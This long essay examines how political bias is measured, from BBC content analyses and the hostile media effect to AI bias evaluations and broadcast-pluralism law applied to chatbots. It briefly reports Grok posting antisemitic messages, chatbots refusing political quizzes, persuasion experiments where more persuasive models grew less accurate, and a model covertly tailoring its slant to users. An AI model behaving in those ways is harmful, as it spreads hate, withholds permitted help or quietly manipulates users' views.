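Counting sources shows more about whom a newsroom listens to. A source is any person or organisation that a report quotes or refers to. In a content analysis, researchers write a coding scheme, a list of questions about things like each source's occupation, party and place in the story, with a fixed set of possible answers. Trained coders apply it to every item in a sample. Two of them code some of the same items separately to check that the results don't depend on who does the coding.

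Cardiff University used this method for a BBC Trust review of the breadth of opinion in the BBC's output. In 2007 John Bridcut had urged the BBC to think of impartiality as a wagon wheel with many unevenly spaced spokes, rather than a seesaw with one view at each end. In *BBC Breadth of Opinion Review*, Wahl-Jorgensen, Sambrook and colleagues checked whether the BBC had taken this advice by comparing a month of its coverage of immigration, religion and Britain's relationship with the European Union in autumn 2007 with the same month in 2012.

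The sample contained 500 stories and 2,165 sources. Politicians and their spokespeople made up 49% of the sources in 2007 and 55% in 2012. In stories about Europe, their share rose from 65% to 79%. Phone-ins and online stories included a wider range of voices, but the flagship programmes still mostly set one party's politicians against the other's.

Wahl-Jorgensen, Berry and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking balance and impartiality in journalism*, drew a stronger conclusion from the same data. Among sources with a clear party affiliation, 45% were Labour and 41% Conservative in 2007, under a Labour government. In 2012, under a Conservative-led coalition, 48% were Conservative and 26% Labour. Governments always get more coverage than oppositions, but Labour's lead in office had been much smaller, and the researchers saw this difference as some evidence of editorial decisions that favoured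 Conservatives.

That may be right, but the count can't establish it, because counting parties measures the range of views only when each party has one view. Half of the 2012 stories were about the European Union, and many of those covered a budget negotiation over which Conservative MPs were quarrelling with their own prime minister. A loyal minister and a rebel each count as one Conservative source, although they disagree.

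Two coders checked 5% of the sample and agreed more than 80% of the time on every measure the article discusses. That is decent agreement for a question with many possible answers, such as a source's occupation. It would mean little for a yes-or-no question whose answer is nearly always no, because two coders who each chose "no" at random nine times in ten would still agree 82% of the time.

The Conversation's *Hard Evidence* recounts that in August 2013 the *Daily Telegraph* reported a study that found the opposite, a left-of-centre bias at the BBC. The Centre for Policy Studies, a right-leaning think tank, had compared the BBC's coverage of think tanks with that of two newspapers. Both studies could be accurate, since they counted different things and compared them with different standards. *The controversial business of researching BBC impartiality*, by Berry, Lewis and colleagues, describes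 attacks on the Cardiff researchers themselves.

A programme can also do well on a count of politicians but worse on its other guests. Cardiff researchers studied 352 editions of *Question Time*, the BBC's weekly panel debate, from 2014 to 2023. They found Labour and the Conservatives both well represented, according to *Cardiff University has settled the BBC bias argument once and for all*, an opinion column in The Media Leader. But the non-politicians who appeared most often tended to be right-wing columnists, and the top five had all written for the *Spectator*, a conservative magazine. It is fair to criticise the producers for whom they kept inviting back, but these repeat guests are weaker evidence about the average panel, because 661 people shared the 1,734 places for non-politicians.

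### Biases that both parties share

The BBC's board later commissioned reviews of single topics that relied more on reading and interviewing than on counting. Michael Blastland, a journalist, and Andrew Dilnot, an economist, reviewed 11,000 items about tax, public spending and debt from the winter of 2021 to 2022. According to the BBC, they found weaknesses that leaned both left and right, which made a charge of systematic political bias hard to sustain.

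Nieman Lab's *This report sees journalistic “bias” less as partisanship* (2023) quotes their findings at length. Some reporters seemed to assume that government debt is simply bad, and one said on air that the government "will have to" take a particular course, as if it had no choice. The BBC also gave far more attention to income tax than to value-added tax (VAT), a tax on purchases, even though everyone pays VAT and the poorest third pay no income tax. People in Wales pay 11% more in VAT than in income tax.

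Counting Labour and Conservative voices would have missed all of this. If both parties argue about income tax and neither mentions VAT, each can get half the airtime while the programme neglects VAT, which matters more to poorer viewers.

Madeleine Sumption's 2024 review of migration coverage found a similar problem. She spoke to more than 100 people and drew on 17 focus groups. The BBC reported that journalists concentrated on small boats crossing the Channel because politicians did, although the boats brought only a few percent of immigrants. Some of the experts she interviewed thought the coverage promoted the government's agenda, while others saw a consistent liberal bias. She declined to combine these criticisms into a judgment of overall bias because that "might miss the point", according to BreakingNews.ie's *Independent review on BBC's migration coverage finds risks to impartiality*.

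Reviews like these can reveal an assumption that nobody thought to include in a coding scheme, but their findings depend on the reviewer. Two teams using Cardiff's scheme should get similar numbers, whereas another economist might have noticed different assumptions about debt.

### One programme, four verdicts

Measuring balance by counting airtime or sources requires a baseline, which is the division that would be balanced. For example, if a programme about a plan to charge drivers for entering a city gives supporters 30 minutes and opponents 20, supporters have 60% of the time, but judging whether that share is balanced requires a baseline.

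| Baseline | Supporters' proper share | Verdict on their 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 10 points too much |
| Votes at the last election for parties that back the charge | 62% | About right |
| Opinion poll on the charge | 35% | 25 points too much |
| Transport economists who expect it to cut traffic | 90% | 30 points too little |

Equal shares suit a question with only two sides. Votes are public and hard to dispute, but people choose a party for many reasons, and a new party has no past votes to count. A poll measures opinion on the charge itself, though the result can depend on the wording. A broadcaster that followed polls closely would also give the least time to the arguments the public had heard least. The economists' opinion is a good baseline for whether traffic would fall, but not for whether a night cleaner should have to pay to drive to work.

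Cardiff's party figures show that this matters in practice. At the 2010 general election, the Conservatives won 36% of the votes and 47% of the seats in the House of Commons. They supplied 48% of party sources in 2012, which was far too high judged by votes but almost exactly right judged by seats. Labour had 29% of the votes and 40% of the seats, so its 26% of sources was slightly low by votes and very low by seats. The Liberal Democrats had the strongest complaint judged by votes. They had won 23% and were in government, but they supplied 6% of the sources, not counting a few that spoke for the coalition as a whole.

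An analyst should choose the baseline and say why before counting anything, because someone who picks it after seeing the counts can reach almost any verdict.

### Why both sides complain

If analysts can't agree on a baseline, asking viewers whether a programme was fair is not a reliable alternative, as Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). In September 1982 Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and people argued bitterly over how far Israel was to blame. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the killings. Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings.

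Students rated the coverage from 1, strongly biased against Israel, to 9, strongly biased in its favour, with 5 as impartial. The pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7. Each group thought the news favoured the other side, a pattern known as the hostile media effect.

The two groups judged the coverage differently partly because they applied different standards. Someone who is sure the facts favour one side will think a report is unfair if it calls the matter uncertain. But the students also disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Israeli students estimated that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while pro-Arab students estimated 26%. Each group expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. Statistical tests indicated that both differences contributed, since the groups still judged the coverage differently after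 the researchers allowed for what each thought it contained.

Better-informed students saw more bias against their side, not less. A broadcaster therefore can't dismiss such complaints as ignorance.

People show this effect only when they feel strongly about the subject. When the same researchers telephoned 160 voters just before the 1980 presidential election, two thirds thought the media had been fair, but 89% of those who saw a bias thought it went against their own candidate. In later pilot studies, readers who cared little about either candidate showed no general tendency to see hostile bias in election articles.

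Complaints from both sides don't show that a programme is balanced, though editors sometimes say they do. If a programme leans left, viewers on the right will complain with good reason and committed viewers on the left will complain anyway, so the editor's inbox will look much the same as it would after a fair programme. The hostile media effect also doesn't show that the complainants are wrong. Vallone and colleagues said they had no independent measure of whether the news was fair. Neutral students rated it 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli students' rating, but the better-informed neutral students' rating was about midway between those of the two camps.

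### What the developers say they want

AI developers face the same choice of baseline when they define a politically neutral answer. When Anthropic published its test, it acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The main developers have described their aims differently.

| Developer | Stated aim | On a disputed political question |
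|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objective by default, with the user in control | Describe the significant views fairly and take no side, unless the user asks for one side's case |
| Anthropic | Fair in the eyes of people across the political spectrum | Give balanced information in neutral terms and don't volunteer opinions |
| Google | A range of views where there is no consensus | Give several perspectives, or the one the user asked for, without judging the user |
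| Meta | Remove bias from its models | Be able to explain both sides |
| xAI | Seek the truth | Look for sources from all parties, and make unpopular claims if the evidence supports them |

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detail about neutrality, and both set limits on it. In late 2025, OpenAI's model specification instructed the model to say plainly that slavery is wrong. In its January 2026 specification, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. It asks Claude to be reticent where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The BBC Trust asked programme-makers to draw a similar distinction between opinion and established fact.

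Of the five, only Meta has named a direction of bias that it wanted to correct. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and blamed the text available on the internet. xAI's aim differs most from the others, since a model that seeks the truth may take a side on a question that the other developers would leave open. In its published instructions from July 2025, xAI also told its chatbot, Grok, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. xAI removed the second instruction after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

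The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* suggests that Anthropic may have been adapting to political demands in the United States, citing training that rewards answers respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The full sentence in Anthropic's account also mentions more progressive viewpoints, which weakens the charge. Such a suspicion is still reasonable in general, because a company that aims for the middle has to decide where the middle is and may feel pressure to move it.

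*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality. A moderate position is still a position, and staying silent can help whichever side is stronger. Even an evasive answer can favor one position. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement of 30%. This is a good argument against promising perfect neutrality, but measurement is still worthwhile because one model can be much more one-sided than another.

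### Questionnaires

The earliest tests asked models questions that researchers ask people. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with American opinion polls, so its baseline is public opinion. Other researchers used the Political Compass, an online quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with short statements and places them on an economic scale and a social scale.

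These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but few users talk to a chatbot that way. A model might tick "agree" on rent control when it has no other option, yet write an excellent case against rent control for a user who wants one. It might also refuse to answer, and a refusal can't be plotted on the compass. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that when researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

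The best case against forced answers comes from a comment on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The commenter argues that forced answers may reveal a model's underlying tendencies, but users experience how the model compensates for those tendencies. The commenter also asks whether a model that scored exactly in the middle would be neutral or biased towards centrism. On one test that forces answers, GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of the models, and the older GPT-4o, from the same company, was one of the most moderate. This doesn't show that users get more slanted answers from GPT-5.6.

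### OpenAI's five versions of a question

OpenAI gave similar reasons for replacing multiple-choice tests with open questions. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral prompt, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes a claim that the country "is being invaded".

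A model called GPT-5 thinking then marked each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user had not asked for only one
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero either. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts made their answers more biased than charged conservative ones.

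That last finding is hard to interpret because the charged liberal and conservative prompts differ in more than their politics. On family values, the liberal prompt is an attack on political opponents, with the claim that conservatives are stripping women of their rights, while the conservative prompt is a complaint about a social trend, phrased as a question about why young women are "brainwashed" against having children. A model could respond to them differently without favouring either side.

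OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT answers are about other subjects, such as recipes or homework. If 1% of answers concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. In absolute terms, 0.01% is 100,000 of every billion answers. The share of political answers that are biased would be more useful, but OpenAI didn't give it.

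### Working a pair of prompts through to a score

Paired prompts avoid this mismatch. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, a second model compares the answers to two requests that differ only in political direction.

Suppose one user asks for a paragraph arguing that voters should have to show photo identification, and another asks for a paragraph arguing that they should not. The first gets 60 words with a single argument and a closing warning that voter fraud is rare. The second gets 140 words with three arguments, some evidence and no warning. Either paragraph might look acceptable alone. The marking, with invented numbers, would go like this:

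1. The grader reads both requests and both answers, and compares their depth, evidence and willingness to help. It puts a probability of 12% on the verdict that the pair is even-handed. If the pass mark is 50%, the pair fails.
2. The grader checks each answer for any acknowledgement of the other side. The first answer has one and the second doesn't.
3. It checks for refusals and finds none.
4. The researchers repeat this for nine more pairs. If eight of the ten pass, the model's even-handedness score is 80%.

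A score of 80% doesn't show which way the model leans, because the two failures might both favour the left or might favour opposite sides. Somebody has to read the failed pairs to find out.

Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, ranging from essays to humour, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. The top four scores differ too little to matter much.

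The grader was Anthropic's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been biased toward itself. It is somewhat reassuring that it scored two rivals' models above itself. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was pleasant but empty, saying only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude failed such pairs. Claude's reading is better, because a user who asked for an argument and didn't get one has not been treated equally. Still, Llama's low score partly reflects how strictly the grader applied its instructions.

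The check for opposing views is harder to turn into a ranking, because a higher score is not always better. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, but someone practising for a debate may want the strongest case for one side and no rebuttal. Adding rebuttals only to conservative essays would be a fault, and the pairing is meant to detect it.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* makes the method public, so outsiders can run the test with their own grader. Anthropic also still includes the test in the system cards (technical reports) it publishes with new models. But several models already score about 95%, so another point or two means little. The test consists of single exchanges about American politics. A harder version would use conversations with many turns or another country's disputes.

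### Asking the users

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare 24 models' answers to 30 political questions for slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. After a small change to the prompt, many models gave answers that users found more neutral and trusted more.

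The hostile media effect predicts that Republicans would see a slant to the left and Democrats a slant to the right. Republicans did see a stronger slant, but Democrats on average also rated the answers as left-leaning. People who say a text favours their own side are harder to dismiss as aggrieved partisans, so the study is better evidence of a real lean than any number of complaints from one party.

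User ratings measure perception, and some readers may see bias in a correct statement. People may also be influenced by a chatbot's reputation when they know its name. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, even without any warning from the researchers. User ratings work best for questions of values and when combined with a check on accuracy.

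### How chatbots describe parties

A voter may want to know what a party stands for rather than whether it is right. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how well AI models identify parties' positions, using the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Both countries have official voting guides in which parties state and explain their positions. The researchers gave each model a party's explanation of its position on an issue, asked what the position was, and compared the answer with the position stated in the guide.

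They also altered the evidence. In some versions they removed the explanation, made it vague, or added a contradictory passage from an opposing party. In others they placed it among irrelevant passages or replaced it with an opponent's view. Three smaller AI models then answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it praised the party's stance or made claims the evidence didn't support.

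In the German test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.8% overall, GPT-5.4 scored 91.3% and Qwen3.6 Flash scored 86.6%. The models rarely praised or criticised a party, and scored 98% on impartiality. They did worse at admitting uncertainty. When two passages contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen often relied on the first one. When the evidence was missing, GPT always declined to answer, while Claude and Qwen usually said it was missing and then answered from memory. Claude's answers from memory were right 93% of the time, so it lost marks for answers that many voters would have found useful. Qwen answered from memory most often for Die Linke, a left-wing party, which scored 28 points below the other parties.

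The models scored worst on impartiality because they toned down parties' language. They did this most to Die Linke and the far-right AfD, and least to the centre-left SPD. Peters and colleagues suggest that the models pull all parties towards one neutral register, so parties whose language is furthest from it lose more of their character. GPT kept more of the original force when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", which suggests that it was responding partly to the name.

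It is easy to miss that a model has toned down a manifesto, because each summary sounds fair. But a voter who reads a calm paraphrase of an angry manifesto learns the policy without learning how angry the people proposing it are. Ofcom's rule against misrepresenting views would be a better guide than a rule about equal treatment, because a model could tone down every party equally and still misrepresent the angriest.

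The evidence for this is only suggestive. The three AI judges agreed less about toned-down language than about any other aspect of impartiality, and no human checked their marking. The researchers had also rewritten the parties' explanations into a standard form before the test, which made the language more intense, so some of the intensity the models removed may not have been in the original. A similar shift appeared in the Dutch data only when the models answered in English, and it was half as strong.

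### Journalists mark the answers

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which reported the largest test of chatbots by broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Using newsroom standards, they checked whether each answer was accurate, supported its claims with sources, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

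They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common failure, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. A month later, a Gemini model had the highest score for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. Both results can be true because an answer can treat both parties alike and cite the wrong source for each.

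The broadcasters had a stake in the results. Chatbots compete with them for audiences and use their journalism, and a newsroom may be quick to call an answer flawed when the answer garbles its own reporting. But the journalists knew the stories well enough to notice mistakes that an AI grader might share with the model it was grading. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's earlier round, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant problems, and in the second round the BBC's figure fell to 37%. Developers have since replaced all of those models.

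Few of the headline problems concerned political slant, and the study had no pairs of opposite requests that could have revealed it. Its criteria would detect a different kind of unfairness, such as a chatbot describing one party's current tax plan but another party's plan from three years ago. The chatbot's tone can be neutral, and only someone who knows the news will notice that it has treated the second party unfairly.

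## Must each outlet be balanced, or only the whole market?

The tests in the previous section assess one programme or one model at a time, as if each had to be balanced by itself. Many countries let even television channels take sides, as long as viewers can find the other sides elsewhere. Britain requires due impartiality from every channel, the United States dropped its version of that duty in 1987, and the European Court of Human Rights accepts both approaches. The old argument that broadcast frequencies are scarce gives little reason to require every chatbot to be neutral. People's reliance on a single chatbot and chatbots' power to persuade are better reasons, but they apply mainly to the few chatbots that most people use.

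### Internal and external pluralism

Internal pluralism means a range of views within each outlet, while external pluralism means a range of views across all outlets together, each of which may take a side, as British newspapers do. The distinction is not always clear, because a station can set one opinionated presenter against another. Barnett says there has been flexibility over the years for stations, such as the talk station LBC, that are clearly even-handed over their whole schedule.

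A market can have one kind without the other. If a country has two left-wing channels and two right-wing ones, each with a loyal audience, all the main opinions are on air but hardly anybody hears both sides. If all four channels instead treat the two main parties equally, every viewer hears both parties, but an argument that neither party makes may not appear anywhere. The BBC made this mistake when it neglected VAT, and the effect would have been worse if every other outlet had followed the same two parties.

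The argument for internal pluralism has four premises:

1. Many people get most of their political information from one outlet.
2. A one-sided outlet changes what they believe, partly by leaving things out, which they can't easily notice.
3. Rival outlets don't correct this, because the people who need the correction aren't watching them.
4. A regulator can judge whether an outlet is balanced without favouring a side itself.

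Some experimental evidence supports the second and third premises. In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for several hours a week. The viewers learned about events that Fox had barely covered and changed some of their opinions, so they had not been getting the other side's news elsewhere. The fourth premise is the weakest, given how the Kennedy and Nixon White Houses used the American rules.

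People who prefer external pluralism start from that weakness. They argue that officials who judge balance will sometimes abuse the power, that a biased outlet does limited harm while opponents can answer it, and that free entry will bring in any view with enough supporters. The last claim is doubtful for views whose supporters have little money. An answer on another channel helps only the people who hear it, so the earlier disagreement over the third premise applies here too.

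### Germany's two tiers

German judges have considered this question for longer than anyone else in Europe. The Federal Constitutional Court (1961) stopped the federal government from running its own television company and required binding rules for a minimum of balance, objectivity and mutual respect in a broadcaster's overall programming.

Public broadcasters had a monopoly at the time. Holtz-Bacha describes how each had a council, with seats for the main groups in society, that was supposed to secure variety from within. According to the German Law Archive, the Court accepted the monopoly mainly because frequencies were scarce and television was extremely expensive to produce.

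The state of Saarland then passed a law allowing private broadcasting, and the Federal Constitutional Court (1981) struck it down because it did too little to secure a range of opinion. Lawmakers could choose the internal or the external model, but they could not leave the matter to the market, even if the shortage of frequencies ended. The judges worried that whoever had the frequencies and the money would dominate public opinion.

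Cable and satellite made room for private channels in Germany in the mid-1980s. In 1986 the Constitutional Court accepted lower standards of balance for them, as long as public broadcasters were still doing their job properly. Private channels are allowed to be less broad and balanced because everyone can turn to a public service that must be both.

Internal pluralism also needs supervisors, who may have loyalties of their own. The Federal Constitutional Court (1991) held that supervisory boards exist to secure diversity of opinion, not to represent organised interests. The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) limited politicians and others close to the state to a third of the seats on public broadcasters' supervisory boards, and barred the executive from controlling who filled the rest.

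### An opposition channel goes off the air

The European Court of Human Rights compared the two models in *NIT v. Moldova* (2022). NIT was a private television channel that favoured Moldova's Communist party, then in opposition. Moldova required any broadcaster that gave one party airtime to promote its position to give the other parties airtime in the same type of programme and time slot. After a series of lesser penalties, the regulator revoked NIT's licence in April 2012.

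According to the judgment on BAILII, a database of court rulings, NIT argued that government politicians refused to speak to its reporters, so it could only broadcast those who would. It also cited the regulator's figures, in which 46% of NIT's news content concerned the governing alliance and only 20% the Communists. But those percentages don't show whether the coverage was favourable or hostile.

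The Court ruled against NIT by 14 votes to 3. It held that judges should weigh the two kinds of pluralism together, because a lack of variety on one channel may matter less if other channels make up for it. But having several channels is not enough if their programmes taken together leave out opinions that people in the country hold. The European Convention on Human Rights does not require either model. The Court's researchers had looked at 34 countries, and all but Monaco required public broadcasters to provide political pluralism. Twenty national or local jurisdictions imposed such a duty on private broadcasters, and 15 did not.

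In a passage that Media Azi quotes, the judges called Moldova's rule "rather strict" but excused it, partly because the case dated from before digital television, when the country had very few national frequencies. The ruling is therefore weaker support for equally strict rules in a market with many channels. Lawpluralism, a university project on pluralism, reads the ruling as allowing balance within outlets to make up for a lack of variety across them, and vice versa.

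In *Case of NIT S.R.L. v. The Republic of Moldova*, the dissenting judges Lemmens, Jelić and Pavli (2022) accepted that NIT's news was biased but objected mainly to the procedure. The regulator had monitored only five days of news, given NIT's lawyer the findings on the day it decided the case, and taken the channel off air within 24 hours.

The dissenters also wrote that internal pluralism is "merely a tool" for achieving external pluralism. NIT seemed to be the only national channel that gave prominence to the opposition, so closing it left Moldovan viewers with a narrower choice. Revoking a licence can remove a view from the market, whereas an order to broadcast a reply adds one. But a channel that has ignored a string of smaller penalties leaves the regulator few other options, and the dissenters conceded that there might have been good reasons to consider revocation.

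They regretted that the majority had said nothing about how the internet might change the case for regulating broadcasters. They still thought European television needed careful regulation, but doubted it always would.

### A left-wing GB News

When the United States abolished the fairness doctrine, it chose external pluralism, which looks for balance across the whole market. It kept a duty on individual outlets only for their treatment of candidates, under the equal time rule. Britain still applies the duty to every broadcaster, which is why a remark by Ofcom's chair in October 2026 caused such controversy.

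Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, appeared before a committee of MPs on 20 October (UK Parliament, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). The MP Rupa Huq asked whether Ofcom was too lenient with GB News, and mentioned criticism by the former Ofcom executive Stewart Purvis. Barnett quotes Cheshire as replying that he would encourage Purvis and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, to set up "a left-wing version of GB News". Rusbridger responded in *GB News is allowed to promote Reform* with a schedule for an imaginary channel called GB Woke, in which the Green Party's leader takes the slot of Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK.

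Cheshire is suggesting external pluralism, which would make sense in a country that let private channels take sides. But the Communications Act applies to each service, and Ofcom's Code lets a broadcaster balance a programme only with others on the same service. If GB News is one-sided enough to break the rules, a left-wing copy would break them too.

Barnett thinks Cheshire either misunderstands the law or doesn't know it. A kinder reading is that the Code allows opinionated presenters who air enough of the other side, so a left-wing channel could lawfully do what Ofcom believes GB News does. That doesn't answer Huq, who was asking whether GB News airs enough of the other side. Cheshire's predecessor, Lord Grade, had also welcomed GB News in the name of "plurality", according to the channel's own report, *GB News critics want to limit free speech to metropolitan liberal elite* (Starkey,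 2026). But a new channel can add variety to the market and still owe its own viewers due impartiality.

The suggestion would also be hard to carry out because, given GB News's losses, a channel with the opposite politics would need a very rich backer. External pluralism in television tends to favour the opinions of people who can afford to fund a channel at a loss.

### Is there a shortage of chatbots?

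The *Red Lion* ruling relied on a shortage of broadcast frequencies, but there is no similar shortage of chatbots. By late 2025 the website Hugging Face, where developers share models, listed more than two million of them, though many were variants of a few originals.

The German Court's other reason, cost, applies better to AI. Few companies can pay to train a leading model from scratch, but changing the politics of an existing one is cheap. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado turned an OpenAI model into a conservative one, RightWingGPT, for less than $300 of computing.

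Finding an audience is harder. Similarweb, a web analytics company, estimated that ChatGPT received roughly two thirds of visits to chatbot websites in January 2026 and Gemini about a fifth. These shares are approximate because they leave out phone apps and chatbots inside other products, and Gemini has grown since. Still, a few companies have most of the users, and a company that also owns a search engine or a phone operating system can put its chatbot in front of people who never chose it.

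Many chatbots might also share a slant. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models leaned liberal, so users could not yet get a balanced range of views by switching between them. The Court made the same point about television in NIT's case, when it said that having several channels was not enough.

The scarcity rationale therefore fails for chatbots in general. The remaining argument, about market concentration, might justify duties for the two or three largest chatbots, but it gives no reason to regulate a small partisan one with a few thousand users.

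### How far can a chatbot move people?

In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court narrowly upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. It accepted that broadcasting had a special influence because television and radio are more immediate and powerful than print and are familiar sources of entertainment in people's homes, reasons it repeated in NIT's case. The judges in *Animal Defenders*, who were writing before chatbots could argue with their users, thought that information on the internet had less impact because people choose what to look at there and don't all see it at once.

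Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such arguments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, a conversation moved people's agreement with a position by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Conversations were 40% to 50% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

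People are harder to persuade about candidates they already know well. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election. In the United States in 2024, a model campaigning for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one campaigning for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, the effect on opposing voters was around 10 points. All of these effects are larger than the usual effect of campaign advertisements on television, the medium whose influence justified the British ban.

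In these experiments, though, the researchers told the models to persuade, and the participants had agreed to a political conversation. Someone who asks ChatGPT what a tariff is doesn't get a sustained argument meant to persuade them. The results are better evidence of how much influence a company could have if it wanted to use it than of the effect of a mild, accidental slant. But a mild slant repeated in millions of answers could still matter, and users would have more trouble noticing it than an open campaign.

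Knowing about a slant gives people some protection. In the 2026 experiment *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economic policy. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, which fits with earlier research cited by Fisher and colleagues, in which models influenced even users who knew about the models' bias. The warning also made a true correction less convincing, so telling people to distrust a chatbot can make them less likely to give up mistaken beliefs.

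### Do people ask more than one?

External pluralism would offset much of this influence if people compared chatbots before making up their minds. The little evidence available suggests that most don't. In late 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with stakes in AI companies, reported that fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another big developer's chatbot. That figure probably excludes people who use one chatbot by choice and another inside a search engine or at work.

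People who use two chatbots may still put each political question to only one of them. Someone might write code with one, plan holidays with the other, and ask about politics in whichever is open. I know of no large study that has counted how often people ask two chatbots the same political question.

Chatbot users also read newspapers, watch television and talk to friends, and they may hear more opinions in a day than a television viewer did in 1969. But chatbots often answer people's follow-up questions too, which used to lead curious people to other sources. If more people come to rely on chatbots for those answers, the premise that people depend on one outlet will be truer of chatbots than it now is of television.

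### Neutral, partisan or steerable

AI researchers have proposed versions of both kinds of pluralism. Fisher and colleagues describe three that matter here.

Under what they call uniform neutrality, a model gives everyone the same answers and treats similar political subjects alike. A question about where to register to vote should get an equally useful answer in a liberal state and a conservative one. This is closest to the British approach, and it suits people who use one chatbot for everything. But a model can give every user the same slanted answer, so it also needs some standard for the content. If every large developer adopts the same standard, all their chatbots will share its mistakes. If that standard wrongly treats an open question as settled, a billion people could miss a serious argument, with no rival chatbot to present it.

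The opposite proposal is a market of openly partisan models, which the paper calls neutrality through diversity. A left-wing user could choose a left-wing model, and a curious one could ask several. Nobody would have to define the centre. The paper's formal test requires the variance between the models' answers to a question to exceed some threshold. That is a poor test of pluralism, because two extreme models could pass it even if the views in between were missing, and so could models that disagreed only because some of them were wrong.

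A worse problem is that people would mostly choose a model that agreed with them. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their views. Partisan newspapers have this problem too, but a newspaper prints the same front page for everyone, so opponents can read it and reply, which they can't do with a million private conversations. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" describing each model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social, with different labels for different countries. The label would help people make an informed choice, though the warning experiment suggests that it would remove only part of a model's influence.

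The third proposal is one model that each user can steer. In the version the paper calls reflective neutrality, the system mirrors the user's bias. A developer could do this cheaply by storing instructions for each user, or more thoroughly by retraining a small part of the model for each one. Users get what they want, and the company doesn't have to impose one slant on everyone. But this combines the weaknesses of both models of pluralism, because the user hears one side, as on a partisan channel, while believing they are using the same general service as everyone else.

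Much depends on whether the user or the model chooses the slant. A user who asks for a libertarian view of housing policy knows the answer will be one-sided, and such an answer is useful to a student or a debater. But if the model guesses from earlier chats that the user is a libertarian and adjusts its answers without saying so, the user has no reason to look for another view. That would be hard to defend even to someone who would leave everything else to the market.

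### Leaving it to competition

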